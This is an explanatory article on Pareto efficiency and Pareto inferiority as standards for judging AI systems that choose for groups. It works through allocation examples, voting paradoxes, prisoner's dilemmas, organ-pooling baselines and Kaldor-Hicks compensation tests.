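# Pareto efficiency and Pareto inferiority as tests of what an AI system chooses for a group

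## What do "Pareto efficient" and "Pareto inferior" mean?

Pareto efficiency is a standard for judging outcomes that affect more than one person. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. If there is such an alternative, the outcome is Pareto-inferior. The name comes from Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer who became an economist. The idea is now basic to economics and voting theory, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have adopted it because AI systems increasingly make choices for groups. For example, a system may divide a budget among departments, or a chatbot may behave the same way towards all its users although they disagree about how it should behave.

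### The vocabulary

A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes from better to worse, with ties allowed. Kenneth Arrow, the American economist who founded the modern theory of collective choice in 1951, required such rankings to be complete and transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

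*Utility* is a number that represents how highly a person ranks an outcome. In the minimal interpretation, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0 represent the same ranking of three outcomes. Economists and philosophers dispute whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. Much of the appeal of Pareto efficiency is that people can apply it without settling this dispute.

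An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or one ranking. This is a very permissive definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, any function from combinations of votes to group decisions counts, so majority rule is an aggregation rule and so is dictatorship. Two voters who each pick one of two options can vote in four combinations. If the group may choose either option or declare a tie, there are already 3⁴ = 81 possible rules, and some of them pick the option that both voters rejected. *Unanimity* is the requirement that excludes those: if everyone prefers A to B, the rule ranks A above B. It fixes the answer in two of the four combinations and leaves three possible answers in each of the others, which cuts the 81 rules to nine. (Both dictatorships are among the nine, so unanimity is a long way from a full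 theory of good rules.)

An outcome is *available* if the chooser could bring it about. A change from one outcome to another is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. An outcome is *Pareto-inferior*, or *dominated*, if changing to another available outcome would be a Pareto improvement, and *Pareto-efficient* if no such change is possible. In symbols, if uᵢ(x) is how well off person i is in outcome x, then y dominates x when uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i and uⱼ(y) > uⱼ(x) for at least one person j. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes.

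Older texts use "Pareto-optimal" to mean Pareto-efficient. Berthonnet and Delclite (2015), in *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency*, examined 10,000 economics publications and found that "efficiency" gradually replaced "optimality" from the 1970s on. The newer word is better because "optimal" suggests a single best outcome, and there are usually many efficient ones.

The phrase "no one worse off" is correct only because preferences are complete. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, notes that many famous writers use "not worse" where the principle needs "at least as good". The two differ for a person who ranks neither a job in law nor a job in music above the other, even when one of them comes with a small raise. Suppose two such people could get any of four pairs of jobs, with the first person's job listed first and a plus sign marking the raise: (law+, law), (law, music+), (music+, music),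 (music, law+). Each pair is better than the next for one person and not worse for the other, and the last pair is related in the same way to the first. The "not worse" wording would therefore rank each pair above the next and the last above the first, which is why Hedden rejects it.

### Two people and three goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, studied how language models share things out, and devised a small problem in which different standards of a good division favor different divisions. Two people, called Ana and Ben here, are to receive three indivisible goods, which we can take to be a laptop, a bicycle and a camera. Ana values the laptop at 45, the bicycle at 20 and the camera at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. A bundle is worth the sum of its parts, so the laptop and the camera together are worth 80 to Ana. Each good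 can go to either person, so there are eight ways to give out all three.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | nothing | (100, 0) | efficient |
| laptop, camera | bicycle | (80, 40) | efficient |
| laptop, bicycle | camera | (65, 25) | inferior to (80, 40) |
| bicycle, camera | laptop | (55, 35) | inferior to (80, 40) |
| laptop | bicycle, camera | (45, 65) | efficient |
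| camera | laptop, bicycle | (35, 75) | efficient |
| bicycle | laptop, camera | (20, 60) | inferior to (45, 65) and (35, 75) |
| nothing | everything | (0, 100) | efficient |

A row fails the test if there is another row in which neither number is lower and at least one is higher. Three rows fail. At (65, 25), Ana could swap her bicycle for Ben's camera and both would gain. At (55, 35), she could swap it for his laptop, and at (20, 60), she could swap it for either of his goods. In all three rows, Ana has the bicycle, which she values least and Ben values most, while Ben has something she would rather have.

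The other five rows are efficient, including both rows in which one person gets everything. When Ana holds all three goods, Ben can gain only if Ana gives up something she values. Efficiency is therefore a weak standard. It requires only that no one can gain without someone else losing, and a very lopsided division can meet that requirement.

A division can be Pareto inferior even when no other division makes both people strictly better off, although every inferior row in the table happens to be worse for both than some other row. Hosseini and Khanna also allow a divider to leave goods unused, and one of the divisions they list gives Ana the laptop and Ben the bicycle but gives the camera to no one, for payoffs of (45, 40). Giving the camera to Ana would change the payoffs to (80, 40), and giving it to Ben would change them to (45, 65), so either way one person gains and the other loses nothing.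 But no division makes both strictly better off, because Ana gets more than 45 only if she has at least two goods, which leaves Ben with at most one, worth no more than 40 to him.

Whether (45, 40) passes depends on which form of the criterion we use. An outcome fails the weak form only if some alternative is strictly better for everyone, so (45, 40) passes. An outcome fails the strong form if some alternative is better for someone and worse for no one, and (45, 40) fails this form because the camera goes unused. "Pareto inferior" usually refers to failing the strong form. Unanimity, as a requirement on rules, corresponds to the weak form. It applies only where everyone strictly prefers one option, so it is also called the weak Pareto principle.

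### What the verdict depends on

Whether an outcome is efficient or inferior depends on which other outcomes are available, so it can change even if nobody's values do. If the donor of the goods stipulates that no one may have both the laptop and the camera, four divisions are ruled out, including (80, 40). The remaining four are all efficient, including (65, 25) and (55, 35), which were inferior before the stipulation.

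Adding alternatives can make an efficient outcome inefficient. Suppose Ana and Ben can share the laptop by time. Ana gets the camera and a quarter of the laptop's time, and Ben gets the bicycle and the other three quarters. If each values laptop time in proportion to their share, Ana gets 35 + 11.25 = 46.25 and Ben gets 40 + 26.25 = 66.25. Both do better than at (45, 65), which was efficient when the laptop had to go to one person. So a claim that an outcome is efficient means little unless we know the alternatives. A program that compares only a handful of divisions may pick one that is efficient among those and still miss another that would make someone better off and no one worse off.

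The criterion also cannot rank two efficient outcomes against each other. If moving from (80, 40) to (35, 75) were a Pareto improvement, (80, 40) would not be efficient. An efficient outcome also need not be a Pareto improvement on an inferior one. The division (55, 35) is inferior and (0, 100) is efficient, but Ana would lose everything in a move from the first to the second. Efficiency depends on how an outcome compares with all the others on the list, whereas a Pareto improvement is a relation between two outcomes, and the two ideas are easy to confuse.

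The criterion does not require comparing Ana's utility with Ben's, because it compares each person's utility only with that same person's utility under other allocations. If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by ten, as if he had been using a bigger scale, the Pareto verdicts stay the same. But a chooser who maximizes total utility would switch from giving Ana the laptop and camera, for a total of 120, to giving Ben everything, for a total of 1,000.

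Pareto arrived at this by correcting a mistake. In an 1894 article on free competition, he first measured everyone's satisfaction in quantities of a common good and added the results, according to *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013). Two fellow economists, Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone, objected that different people's satisfactions cannot be summed. Pareto reworked the proof so that it depended on whether a change in production moved everyone in the same direction. Collective welfare had certainly risen if everyone gained, but he had no common unit for weighing some people's gains against others' losses. In his 1906 *Manual*, quoted in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012), he described a society as being at its maximum when every small move away from its position benefits some members and harms others. This definition is close to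 the weak form, but it covers only small moves.

The idea became central in the 1930s, when a group of economists stopped comparing utility between people. Lionel Robbins had argued that such comparisons have no place in economic science, and Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, agreed. Hicks likened the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. One could weight the readings and add them up, but Hicks saw no good reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones. He instead called an economy optimal when each person is as well off as any reorganisation could make them without leaving someone else worse off.

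He saw at once that there would be indefinitely many such optima, differing in who holds the wealth, and that some of them can't be reached from a given starting point unless somebody loses. (From (20, 60) in the table, Pareto improvements lead to (45, 65) and (35, 75), but moving to (80, 40) would leave Ben 20 worse off.) Most public policies hurt someone, so few of them are Pareto improvements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes how Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor soon turned to less restrictive tests, based on whether the winners could compensate the losers. The ban on comparisons didn't last either. Amartya Sen, among others, later argued that someone who ranks outcomes by social welfare may need them.

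### Prospects and results

When chance plays a part, one can judge a choice *ex ante*, by people's prospects before chance is resolved, or *ex post*, by what they end up with.

Suppose there is one concert ticket, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other, and Ana and Ben toss a fair coin for it. Ex post (after the toss), the payoffs are (1, 0) or (0, 1). Ex ante (before the toss), each has an even chance, so the expected payoffs are (½, ½). The toss is efficient both ex ante and ex post, because one person can gain only if the other loses. It is not a Pareto improvement on giving Ana the ticket, because her expected payoff would fall from 1 to ½. Many people still think the toss is the better procedure. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this intuition to object to ranking prospects by expected social welfare, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. A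 planner who ranks prospects this way, and does not mind which of the two gets the ticket, must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the ticket to either person outright, even though only the toss gives them equal prospects.

The two points of view agree about efficiency in the ticket example, but they can disagree when dividing the laptop, bicycle and camera. A lottery with a three-quarters chance of (35, 75) and a one-quarter chance of (80, 40) has expected payoffs of (46.25, 66.25), so beforehand both people prefer it to the sure division (45, 65). Afterwards, one of them will be worse off than under the sure division, because either Ana has 35 instead of 45 or Ben has 40 instead of 65. The sure division is efficient among the eight possible divisions, but inferior ex ante once lotteries are available.

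A lottery that is Pareto efficient ex ante can only end in Pareto-efficient outcomes. If it could end in a Pareto-inferior outcome, replacing that outcome with one that dominates it would make the lottery better for someone and worse for no one. But a lottery can be inefficient ex ante even when all its possible outcomes are efficient.

With lotteries, Ana's utilities must reflect how she weighs risks as well as how she ranks outcomes, because a ranking alone doesn't determine whether she would accept a gamble between 35 and 80 in place of a sure 45. Her utilities still don't need to be on the same scale as Ben's. The example also assumes that Ana and Ben agree on the odds, which is easy with a lottery but much harder with most plans.

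### People and objectives

Engineers use the same terms in a different sense. In multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with several goals at once, a design is Pareto-efficient if no other design does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The set of such designs is called the "Pareto front". According to Ehrgott, the economist Ian Little wrote of a Pareto "optimum" in 1950 when discussing income distribution, but the mathematicians and economists who founded the optimisation theory around 1951 wrote of "efficient" or "admissible" points and did not mention Pareto. The earliest optimisation articles Ehrgott could find that use Pareto's name date from 1970.

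The engineer's Pareto front uses the same mathematics with different axes. A developer may plot versions of a chatbot by helpfulness and harmlessness, with each score coming from a reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to score responses). Those axes represent objectives, not people who can be made better or worse off. Suppose version X scores 60 for helpfulness and 90 for harmlessness, and version Y scores 85 and 80. Neither beats the other on both scores, so both are on the engineer's front. But if every user prefers Y to X, then X is Pareto-inferior for the users. Suppose a third version, Z, scores only 55 and 75, but writes in a plain style that one user likes best. Z is off the engineer's front because X and Y both beat it on both scores, yet it is Pareto-efficient among the users because replacing it with X or Y would leave that one user worse off.

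## Why does choosing a Pareto-inferior outcome count against a rule?

Voting theorists usually reject a rule that sometimes picks a Pareto-inferior outcome. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, compared 17 procedures for electing one candidate and 14 kinds of perverse result. He thinks we should weigh most of these results partly by how likely they are. But he reports a wide consensus that a few, including electing a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate, are "cardinal sins" that disqualify a procedure however rarely they occur. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, note that most analyses of voting systems treat inefficiency as sufficient grounds for rejection.

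### The argument from unanimity

Suppose a rule for dividing the laptop, bicycle and camera gives Ana and Ben payoffs of (55, 35) when it could have given them (80, 40). The objection to the rule goes like this:

1. A better division was available.
2. Both people would accept a change to it.
3. So neither would have had a complaint if the rule had picked it.
4. The point of a rule for dividing things between people is to serve those people.
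5. Picking (55, 35) serves neither of them, so the rule has failed at its job.

Accepting most other criticisms of voting rules means favoring some voters over others. If a rule passes over a candidate whom 60% of voters prefer, the other 40% may welcome the result. Neither Ana nor Ben would welcome (55, 35), so anyone who defends it has to appeal to something other than what they want.

The argument is a little weaker when only some people gain. If the camera is lying unused and Ana gets it, Ben is no better or worse off, so he has no reason to object to the change or ask for it. The critic has to add that Ana's gain is reason enough for the change when Ben loses nothing, which few people would deny.

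Step 4 assumes that only the people counted matter. Suppose two shops let software set their prices, and the programs keep undercutting each other. Both shops would earn more if both charged more, so low prices are Pareto-inferior if we count only the shops, but not if we also count the customers, who would have to pay more. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) would ideally count everyone an AI system affects, and they note that small children and animals may need someone to represent them. In practice, developers have often recruited the people who judge a model's answers through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk, so even unanimous agreement among those judges is weak evidence that everyone the system affects would agree.

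Step 5 infers what is good for people from what they prefer, which is valid only if they prefer what is good for them. Step 3 assumes that people can complain only about outcomes. Suppose a committee votes for plan y under rules all its members accepted, but the secretary, who knows that every member prefers plan x, announces that x has won. The members all get a plan they prefer, but they may still object to what the secretary did. We could keep the assumption by counting "x by fraud" and "x by vote" as different outcomes. But then we could no longer tell which outcome is better just from knowing that everyone prefers plan x to plan y.

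Given those assumptions, the argument is hard to reject, but several sensible procedures sometimes choose Pareto-inferior outcomes.

### Majority votes taken in sequence

Ana, Ben and a third person, Cleo, have to choose one of four plans: x, y, a and b. From best to worst, Ana ranks them x, y, b, a; Ben ranks them a, x, y, b; and Cleo ranks them b, a, x, y. They vote on two plans at a time, drop the loser and put the winner up against the next plan.

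They first vote between x and a, and a wins because Ben and Cleo prefer it. Then b beats a with the votes of Ana and Cleo. Finally, y beats b with the votes of Ana and Ben. So the group adopts y, although all three prefer x to y.

A majority decided every vote. But x lost in the first vote, so the group never compared it with y, which it would have beaten 3–0. If the group had voted first between a and b, b would have won, x would then have beaten b and y in turn, and the same three people would have adopted x.

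As Felsenthal points out, this failure requires majority preferences that run in a circle. Some plan beat x, another may have beaten that one, and so on until y won. Since everyone prefers x to y, these preferences form a circle. In Felsenthal's example, 11 voters elect candidate b after votes of 6–5, 6–5 and 8–3, even though all 11 prefer candidate a.

Legislatures in several countries, including the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland, use this kind of procedure to choose between versions of a bill (Apesteguia et al., 2014). The procedure probably doesn't go badly wrong very often. In *Paradoxes of Voting*, Fishburn (1974) generated random rankings by computer and concluded that the more extreme forms of this paradox, and of four others, are very unlikely in practice.

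Voters can also avoid a dominated outcome by looking ahead. In the example, Cleo can see that b would lose to y in the last vote. If she therefore votes for a over b, a goes on to beat y, and a is efficient because it is Ben's favorite. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, reports that voters never end up with a dominated outcome if each vote eliminates one option and they anticipate the later votes. An AI system that predicts which of two plans each person likes better, and then tallies the predictions, lacks this protection because it simulates voters who answer each question honestly and never look ahead.

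### Deciding issue by issue

Now suppose a chatbot serves the same three people as a team and has three optional settings. It can make jokes, ask questions before it answers, and add warnings to its answers. For each setting, two people mildly like it and the third can't stand it.

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | −3 | +1 | +1 | 2–1 in favor |
| Questions | +1 | −3 | +1 | 2–1 in favor |
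| Warnings | +1 | +1 | −3 | 2–1 in favor |
| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

A system that settles each question by predicted majority will turn everything on and leave all three people at −1, whereas they would all be at 0 with everything off. Of the eight possible combinations of settings, everything on is the only Pareto-inferior one.

More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because the system has already predicted every vote correctly. The votes don't record how much people care. If each opponent lost only 1.5 instead of 3, the votes would be the same, but turning everything on would leave each person at +0.5, which is better for everyone than turning everything off.

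Like majority rule, any rule that treats the three people alike, handles each setting in the same way and uses only the yes-or-no votes on it will choose a Pareto-inferior outcome in one of these two cases. Every setting has two votes for and one against, so the rule must turn all of them on or all of them off. Everyone is worse off with all the settings on than with all of them off if opponents lose 3, but the reverse is true if they lose 1.5.

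Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, proved the general result. They consider at least two voters and at least two proposals, each of which the group must accept or reject. The same voting rule decides each proposal separately and is anonymous, meaning it ignores who cast which ballot. Voters are honest and have *separable* preferences, so someone who wants a proposal to pass wants it to pass whatever happens to the others. They may otherwise rank the possible packages of decisions in any way. With three or more proposals, or an even number of voters, no such rule guarantees a Pareto-efficient package. Majority rule guarantees one when there are exactly two proposals and an odd number of voters, and it is the only anonymous rule that does.

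The proof depends on whether the winning package is anyone's favorite. If it is, it can't be Pareto-inferior, because any change would make that person worse off. If it is nobody's favorite, every voter disagrees with it on at least one proposal, and each might care more about that proposal than about all the others put together. In that case, they would all prefer the exact opposite package. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, the two winning majorities must share at least one voter, and that voter gets their favorite package.

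Benoît and Kornhauser show that using different rules for different questions, or giving some people more votes than others, does little to prevent Pareto-inferior outcomes. They consider elections for several named posts, such as sheriff, judge and fire chief, in which the rule fills each post based only on how voters rank the candidates for that post. Voters are honest, and their preferences are separable and have no ties. Every post has at least two candidates, and there are either three or more posts, or two posts, at least one of which has three or more candidates. Under these conditions, the only rule that always elects a Pareto-efficient group of officials is a dictatorship, in which a single voter's favorites win every post.

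A Pareto-inferior outcome can be much worse for everyone than an available alternative. In one example, voters fill two posts, with three candidates for each. The most popular candidate for each post wins, but every voter ranks the resulting pair seventh out of the nine possible pairs, and another pair is in everyone's top four.

These theorems allow people to care much more about some issues than about others. If all voters instead rank packages by how many proposals go their way, majority rule never chooses a Pareto-inferior package, as Özkal-Sanver and Sanver point out. Majority rule minimizes the total number of disagreements between the voters and the package, and any Pareto improvement would have to lower that total, so none can exist. The assumption may be reasonable for a list of minor formatting choices, but it's a poor one when the list includes something that one user finds unbearable.

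Changing the questions on the ballot may also help. A single vote between "everything on" and "everything off" would go 3–0 for off. In *Voting on multiple issues*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) studied voters who want the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal point. They found that well-chosen changes to the issues on the ballot can raise welfare.

Voting on issues one at a time, so that people can react to earlier decisions, does not reliably prevent Pareto-inferior outcomes. In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang assume that voters know one another's preferences and anticipate every later vote. Ten yes-or-no issues have 1,024 possible outcomes. With 201 or more voters, there are preferences that lead such a group to an outcome Pareto-dominated by 969 of the others. If each vote instead eliminates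 one option, looking ahead does prevent Pareto-inferior outcomes.

### Separate agents for separate users

A group can also reach a Pareto-inferior outcome without any common procedure. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an AI assistant that books restaurant tables, and each assistant can send the booking site either one request or thousands. Flooding the site gets a user ahead of the other, but if both assistants do it, the site slows to a crawl. The payoffs, with Ana's first, might be these:

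| | Ben's assistant sends one | Ben's assistant floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant sends one** | (3, 3) | (0, 4) |
| **Ana's assistant floods** | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. If Ben's assistant sends one request, Ana gets 4 if her assistant floods and 3 if it also sends one. If Ben's assistant floods, she gets 1 if hers floods too and 0 if it doesn't. The same is true for Ben, so two assistants that each care only about their own user will both flood. They end at (1, 1), the only Pareto-inferior outcome of the four.

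Neither assistant has passed over a Pareto improvement that it could have made alone. When Ben's assistant floods, Ana's can bring about only (1, 1) or (0, 4), and neither of those dominates the other. The two assistants can reach (3, 3) only together. So the objection is better aimed at the arrangement, and at whoever could change it, than at the assistants. Making each assistant more devoted to its own user would not change the outcome, but the booking site could cap requests, or a company that supplies both assistants could limit them both.

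As with the shops, we should check who else is affected before we help the players cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects who would both get shorter sentences if neither confessed. Mutual confession is Pareto-inferior for the suspects, but the public may be happy with it.

### Rules that pass

A group can easily avoid choosing a Pareto-inferior outcome when it chooses from a single list of options and has everyone's complete ranking of them. In Felsenthal's comparison, 14 of the 17 procedures never elect a candidate if there is another whom every voter prefers. The defect can therefore count against the rules that have it, whereas it would be no reason to reject any particular rule if every rule had it.

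If everyone prefers candidate x to candidate y, it's easy to check that the simplest voting rules won't elect y. Under plurality voting, where each person votes for one candidate, y is nobody's first choice and gets no votes. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so x gets at least one more point than y from every voter, and y can't win. Arrow's theorem shows that it is much harder to combine this property, called unanimity, with other reasonable conditions.

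Felsenthal's three exceptions are voting in sequence, approval voting and a method that Thomas Schwartz proposed. Schwartz's method can keep every option in a circle of majorities, including y in the example of the four plans. Under approval voting, people mark all the candidates they find acceptable, and the ballot doesn't record which of those they like best. In Felsenthal's example, three voters each approve of their top three candidates out of four. Candidates a and b tie with three approvals each, and a random tie-break elects b half the time, although all three voters prefer a to b.

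A failure usually means that the procedure has lost or ignored information that matters to the choice. Approval ballots leave out part of each ranking. Votes in sequence never compare some of the options, and votes on separate issues never compare whole packages. If we instead treat the eight combinations of chatbot settings as eight candidates and apply the Borda count (with half a point for a tie), turning everything off comes first with 12 points and turning everything on comes last with 9.

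### Replies to the objection

One reply is that nobody may know a better option exists. The votes on the chatbot's settings are the same whether the opponents lose 3 or 1.5, so someone who has only the votes can't tell whether turning every setting on is better or worse for everyone than turning every setting off. This excuses the person who counted the votes, but whether it excuses the choice of voting rule depends on how hard it would have been to find out more. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver note that 17 yes-or-no proposals produce 131,072 packages, and no voter is going to rank them all. Benoît and Kornhauser accept that simplicity may be a strong argument for voting on one post at a time.

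An AI system that can predict what people think of each setting can also try to predict what they think of whole combinations, without asking anyone to fill in a longer ballot. It doesn't need to examine every combination to catch the worst mistakes. A sensible first check is to compare the combination it has chosen with its exact opposite.

Benoît and Kornhauser also concede that large electorates will rarely elect a Pareto-inferior group of officials, because almost every possible group will be somebody's favorite. But in a large group, a procedure can have the same flaw and hardly ever fail the test. If a fourth person who gains 1 from each setting joins the chatbot's team, turning everything on gives (−1, −1, −1, +3). This outcome is efficient, but the first three people are no better off than before.

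A different reply is that a rule may have other virtues that are incompatible with always choosing efficiently. One important virtue of voting on issues separately is that nobody gains by lying. Ana can affect a setting only when her vote decides it, and then she does best to vote for what she wants. Suppose the system instead asked people for their gains and losses and turned on each setting with a positive total. If everyone answered honestly, each total would be −1 and every setting would stay off. But Ana could get the questions she likes by reporting a gain of 3 instead of 1. If all three people exaggerated their gains this way, every setting would come on again.

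This conflict also arises beyond the example. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, covers rules that decide which items from a list to accept when people have separable preferences. If every combination must be possible and nobody may gain by misreporting, the rule has to decide each item separately, based on whether the people who want it form a sufficient group, such as one that is large enough. According to the chapter, such rules are generally not Pareto-efficient. *Aggregation* also suggests that developers who train a language model to be helpful, harmless and honest could combine people's judgments on each criterion independently if their preferences are separable. But separable preferences don't guarantee a Pareto-efficient result. In the chatbot example, all three people have separable preferences and still end up with the only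 combination that is worse for everyone than some other combination.

This reply is good when the rule's defender can name the virtue and show that having it requires accepting the inefficiency. Honest voting and leaving people in charge of their own affairs are both serious candidates. Amartya Sen showed that the second can also conflict with unanimity. But the defense fails if a critic can offer a better rule. Defenders of the sequence of votes on the four plans can't appeal to honesty, because it too gives people reasons to misreport their preferences, as Cleo's vote for plan a showed.

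Finally, everyone may prefer the dominating option for bad reasons. *Aggregation* describes a smart pantry that offers someone Doritos and records that they always take them. The person may want to eat better and give in only because the Doritos are there. If three housemates all behave like this, a pantry that stocks fruit instead of Doritos looks Pareto-inferior according to their recorded choices, even though it may be better for all three. The chapter also cites studies in which doctors' prescribing changed over the day as they tired, so even expert choices can reflect fatigue as well as judgment.

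If such an explanation is correct, people don't really all agree, or their agreement is a poor guide to what would serve them. But anyone could defend almost any unpopular choice by claiming that everyone who dislikes it is mistaken. The person who stocks the fruit needs evidence beyond their own opinion of Doritos, such as what the housemates say they want when they aren't hungry.

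## What does the criterion leave undecided when one person's gain is another's loss?

A society can be Pareto-optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting", as Amartya Sen wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). If the goods were food and Ben were starving, the division that gives Ana everything would still be efficient, as long as giving up any of the food would make her worse off.

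Some economists would reply that the criterion was never meant to settle such cases. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* describes a peer reviewer who insisted that, as any economist knows, the principle concerns efficiency and not fair allocation. But it's easy to start treating an efficient outcome as if it were as good as any other. According to Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions*, economists who ruled out all comparisons between people had only the Pareto principle left, and they counted all efficient states as equally good.

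When neither of two outcomes is a Pareto improvement on the other, we should treat the question of which is better as open, not as a tie. Suppose such outcomes were always equally good, and each pair of numbers shows what two people get. Then (100, 0) would be exactly as good as both (80, 40) and (55, 35), which would make those two equally good, even though both people prefer (80, 40).

### Starting points and vetoes

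A chooser who only has to pick an efficient division can pick any of the five, but has fewer options if no one may end up worse off than at the start. The only Pareto improvement on (55, 35) is (80, 40), and the only two on (20, 60) are (45, 65) and (35, 75). An efficient division has no Pareto improvements, so if Ana starts with everything, the chooser must let her keep it all.

In principle, this gives each person a veto. But when Ana has everything, Ben's veto is useless because no change could hurt him, whereas Ana can block all seven of the other divisions. Similarly, taking a dollar from a billionaire to feed a destitute person is not a Pareto improvement if the billionaire would rather keep the dollar. How people got what they have makes no difference. If Ana has the bicycle only because she stole it from Ben, making her return it still leaves her 20 worse off.

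Pareto improvements also become harder to find as the group grows. Suppose a developer wants to change how a chatbot behaves, and each user has a 99% chance of liking the new version at least as much as the old one. If users' reactions are independent, the chance that none of 1,000 users loses is about 1 in 23,000. A developer who accepted only Pareto improvements would hardly ever change the chatbot.

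The result therefore depends heavily on which starting point, or *baseline*, the system protects. If an AI system divides a budget among a company's departments, the obvious baseline is each department's current budget. This is easy to observe, and people have made plans around it. But it also preserves the effects of any luck or wrongdoing that shaped the current budgets, and departments that expect this year's spending to be next year's minimum have a reason to overspend.

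The baseline could instead be what each department would have if the system didn't exist. This makes sense when departments can leave, because it gives each of them a reason to stay. Its drawbacks are that someone has to estimate the baseline, and that departments that would do well on their own get the most protection.

The baseline could also be equal shares. If Ana and Ben each have every good half the time, their payoffs are (50, 50), and none of the eight divisions of whole goods improves on that. But if Ana takes the camera, Ben takes the bicycle and they keep sharing the laptop equally, both get 57.5. Many people would find this result attractive, mostly because of the equal start, which is not part of the Pareto criterion.

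A system that acts repeatedly has a further problem if it treats each result as the next baseline. Starting from (20, 60), it might first move to (45, 65). Then (35, 75) is no longer an improvement, because Ana would lose 10. Had the system considered (35, 75) first, it could have moved there and stopped. How the gain is divided therefore depends on the order in which the system happens to examine the options.

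### Pooled waiting lists for organs

The choice of baseline has large consequences in organ allocation. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that either keep separate waiting lists or share one. With separate lists, a donated organ is wasted if no compatible patient is waiting in the region. A pooled system could copy the separate allocations and also use the organs they would waste, so some pooled policy always makes every region better off on average than it would be on its own. But treating all patients equally often doesn't achieve this.

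Okada roughly calibrated the model to US kidney data from 2023, with 11 regions, and compared three policies. The percentages below are the chances that a new patient in the region eventually gets a transplant.

| | Separate lists | One list, equal treatment | Pooled, no region loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants per day | 82.27 | 84.39 | 84.39 |
| Region 3 | 72% | 66% | 84% |
| Region 6 | 99.95% | 66% | 100% |
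| Region 9 | 46% | 66% | 46% |
| Regions worse off than with separate lists | – | 4 | 0 |

Both pooled policies produce 2.58% more transplants than separate lists. Both are efficient among the regions, since they waste no usable kidney and one region can gain only if another loses. So we can't use efficiency to decide whether a patient in region 9 should have a 66% or a 46% chance of a transplant.

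If no region may lose, patients in region 6 keep their near-certain chance of a transplant because the region recovers about 1.3 kidneys for every new patient, while region 9 recovers fewer than half a kidney per new patient. The requirement doesn't determine who gets the extra transplants. The solution in the table is one of several that do equally well, and it gives nearly all the gain to region 3. On the same figures, giving the whole gain to region 9 would raise its patients' chances to about 70% and leave chances in every other region unchanged.

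Okada's argument for using separate lists as the baseline is mainly practical. Regions that lose organs may resist pooling, and there have been complaints in the United States about organs leaving the Midwest. This explains why a planner might have to protect region 6, but it doesn't show that its patients deserve better odds than patients elsewhere. (The calibration isn't an assessment of the current US system, which already shares kidneys across wider areas. It treats all kidneys as one type and assumes that every patient is equally likely to match.)

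Patients can also lose even when their region does not. In another of Okada's examples, pooling leaves a region's average outcome unchanged, but its lower-priority patients' chance of a transplant falls from 26% to 17% while its higher-priority patients gain. A planner can protect each group of patients separately, which reduces the total benefit by 4.4% in this example. This protects only each group's long-run average, so an individual patient may still not get an organ they would have received under separate lists.

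### Compensation that nobody has to pay

A change can pass the compensation tests of Kaldor and Hicks even if it makes some people worse off. It passes Kaldor's version if the winners could pay the losers enough to make the change and the payment together a Pareto improvement.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's payoffs are the dollar amounts they would be willing to pay. In a move from (45, 65) to (80, 40), Ana gains 35 and Ben loses 25. If she paid him 30, they would end at (50, 70), and both would be better off than at the start. Hicks asked instead whether the losers could pay the winners to give up the change. Ben would offer at most 25, and Ana would want at least 35, so the move passes this version as well.

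When people can pay in dollars and the payments don't affect how much they value the goods, a change passes the test exactly when it raises total willingness to pay. The best division by this test is always (80, 40), whose total is 120. Even if Ben starts with everything, taking the laptop and the camera away from him passes the test.

A move can pass the test without making people happier overall. If Ana is rich, she may offer more for the laptop than Ben can afford, even though he needs it more. Adding up people's dollars is therefore still a way of comparing people, and it usually gives more weight to those with more money.

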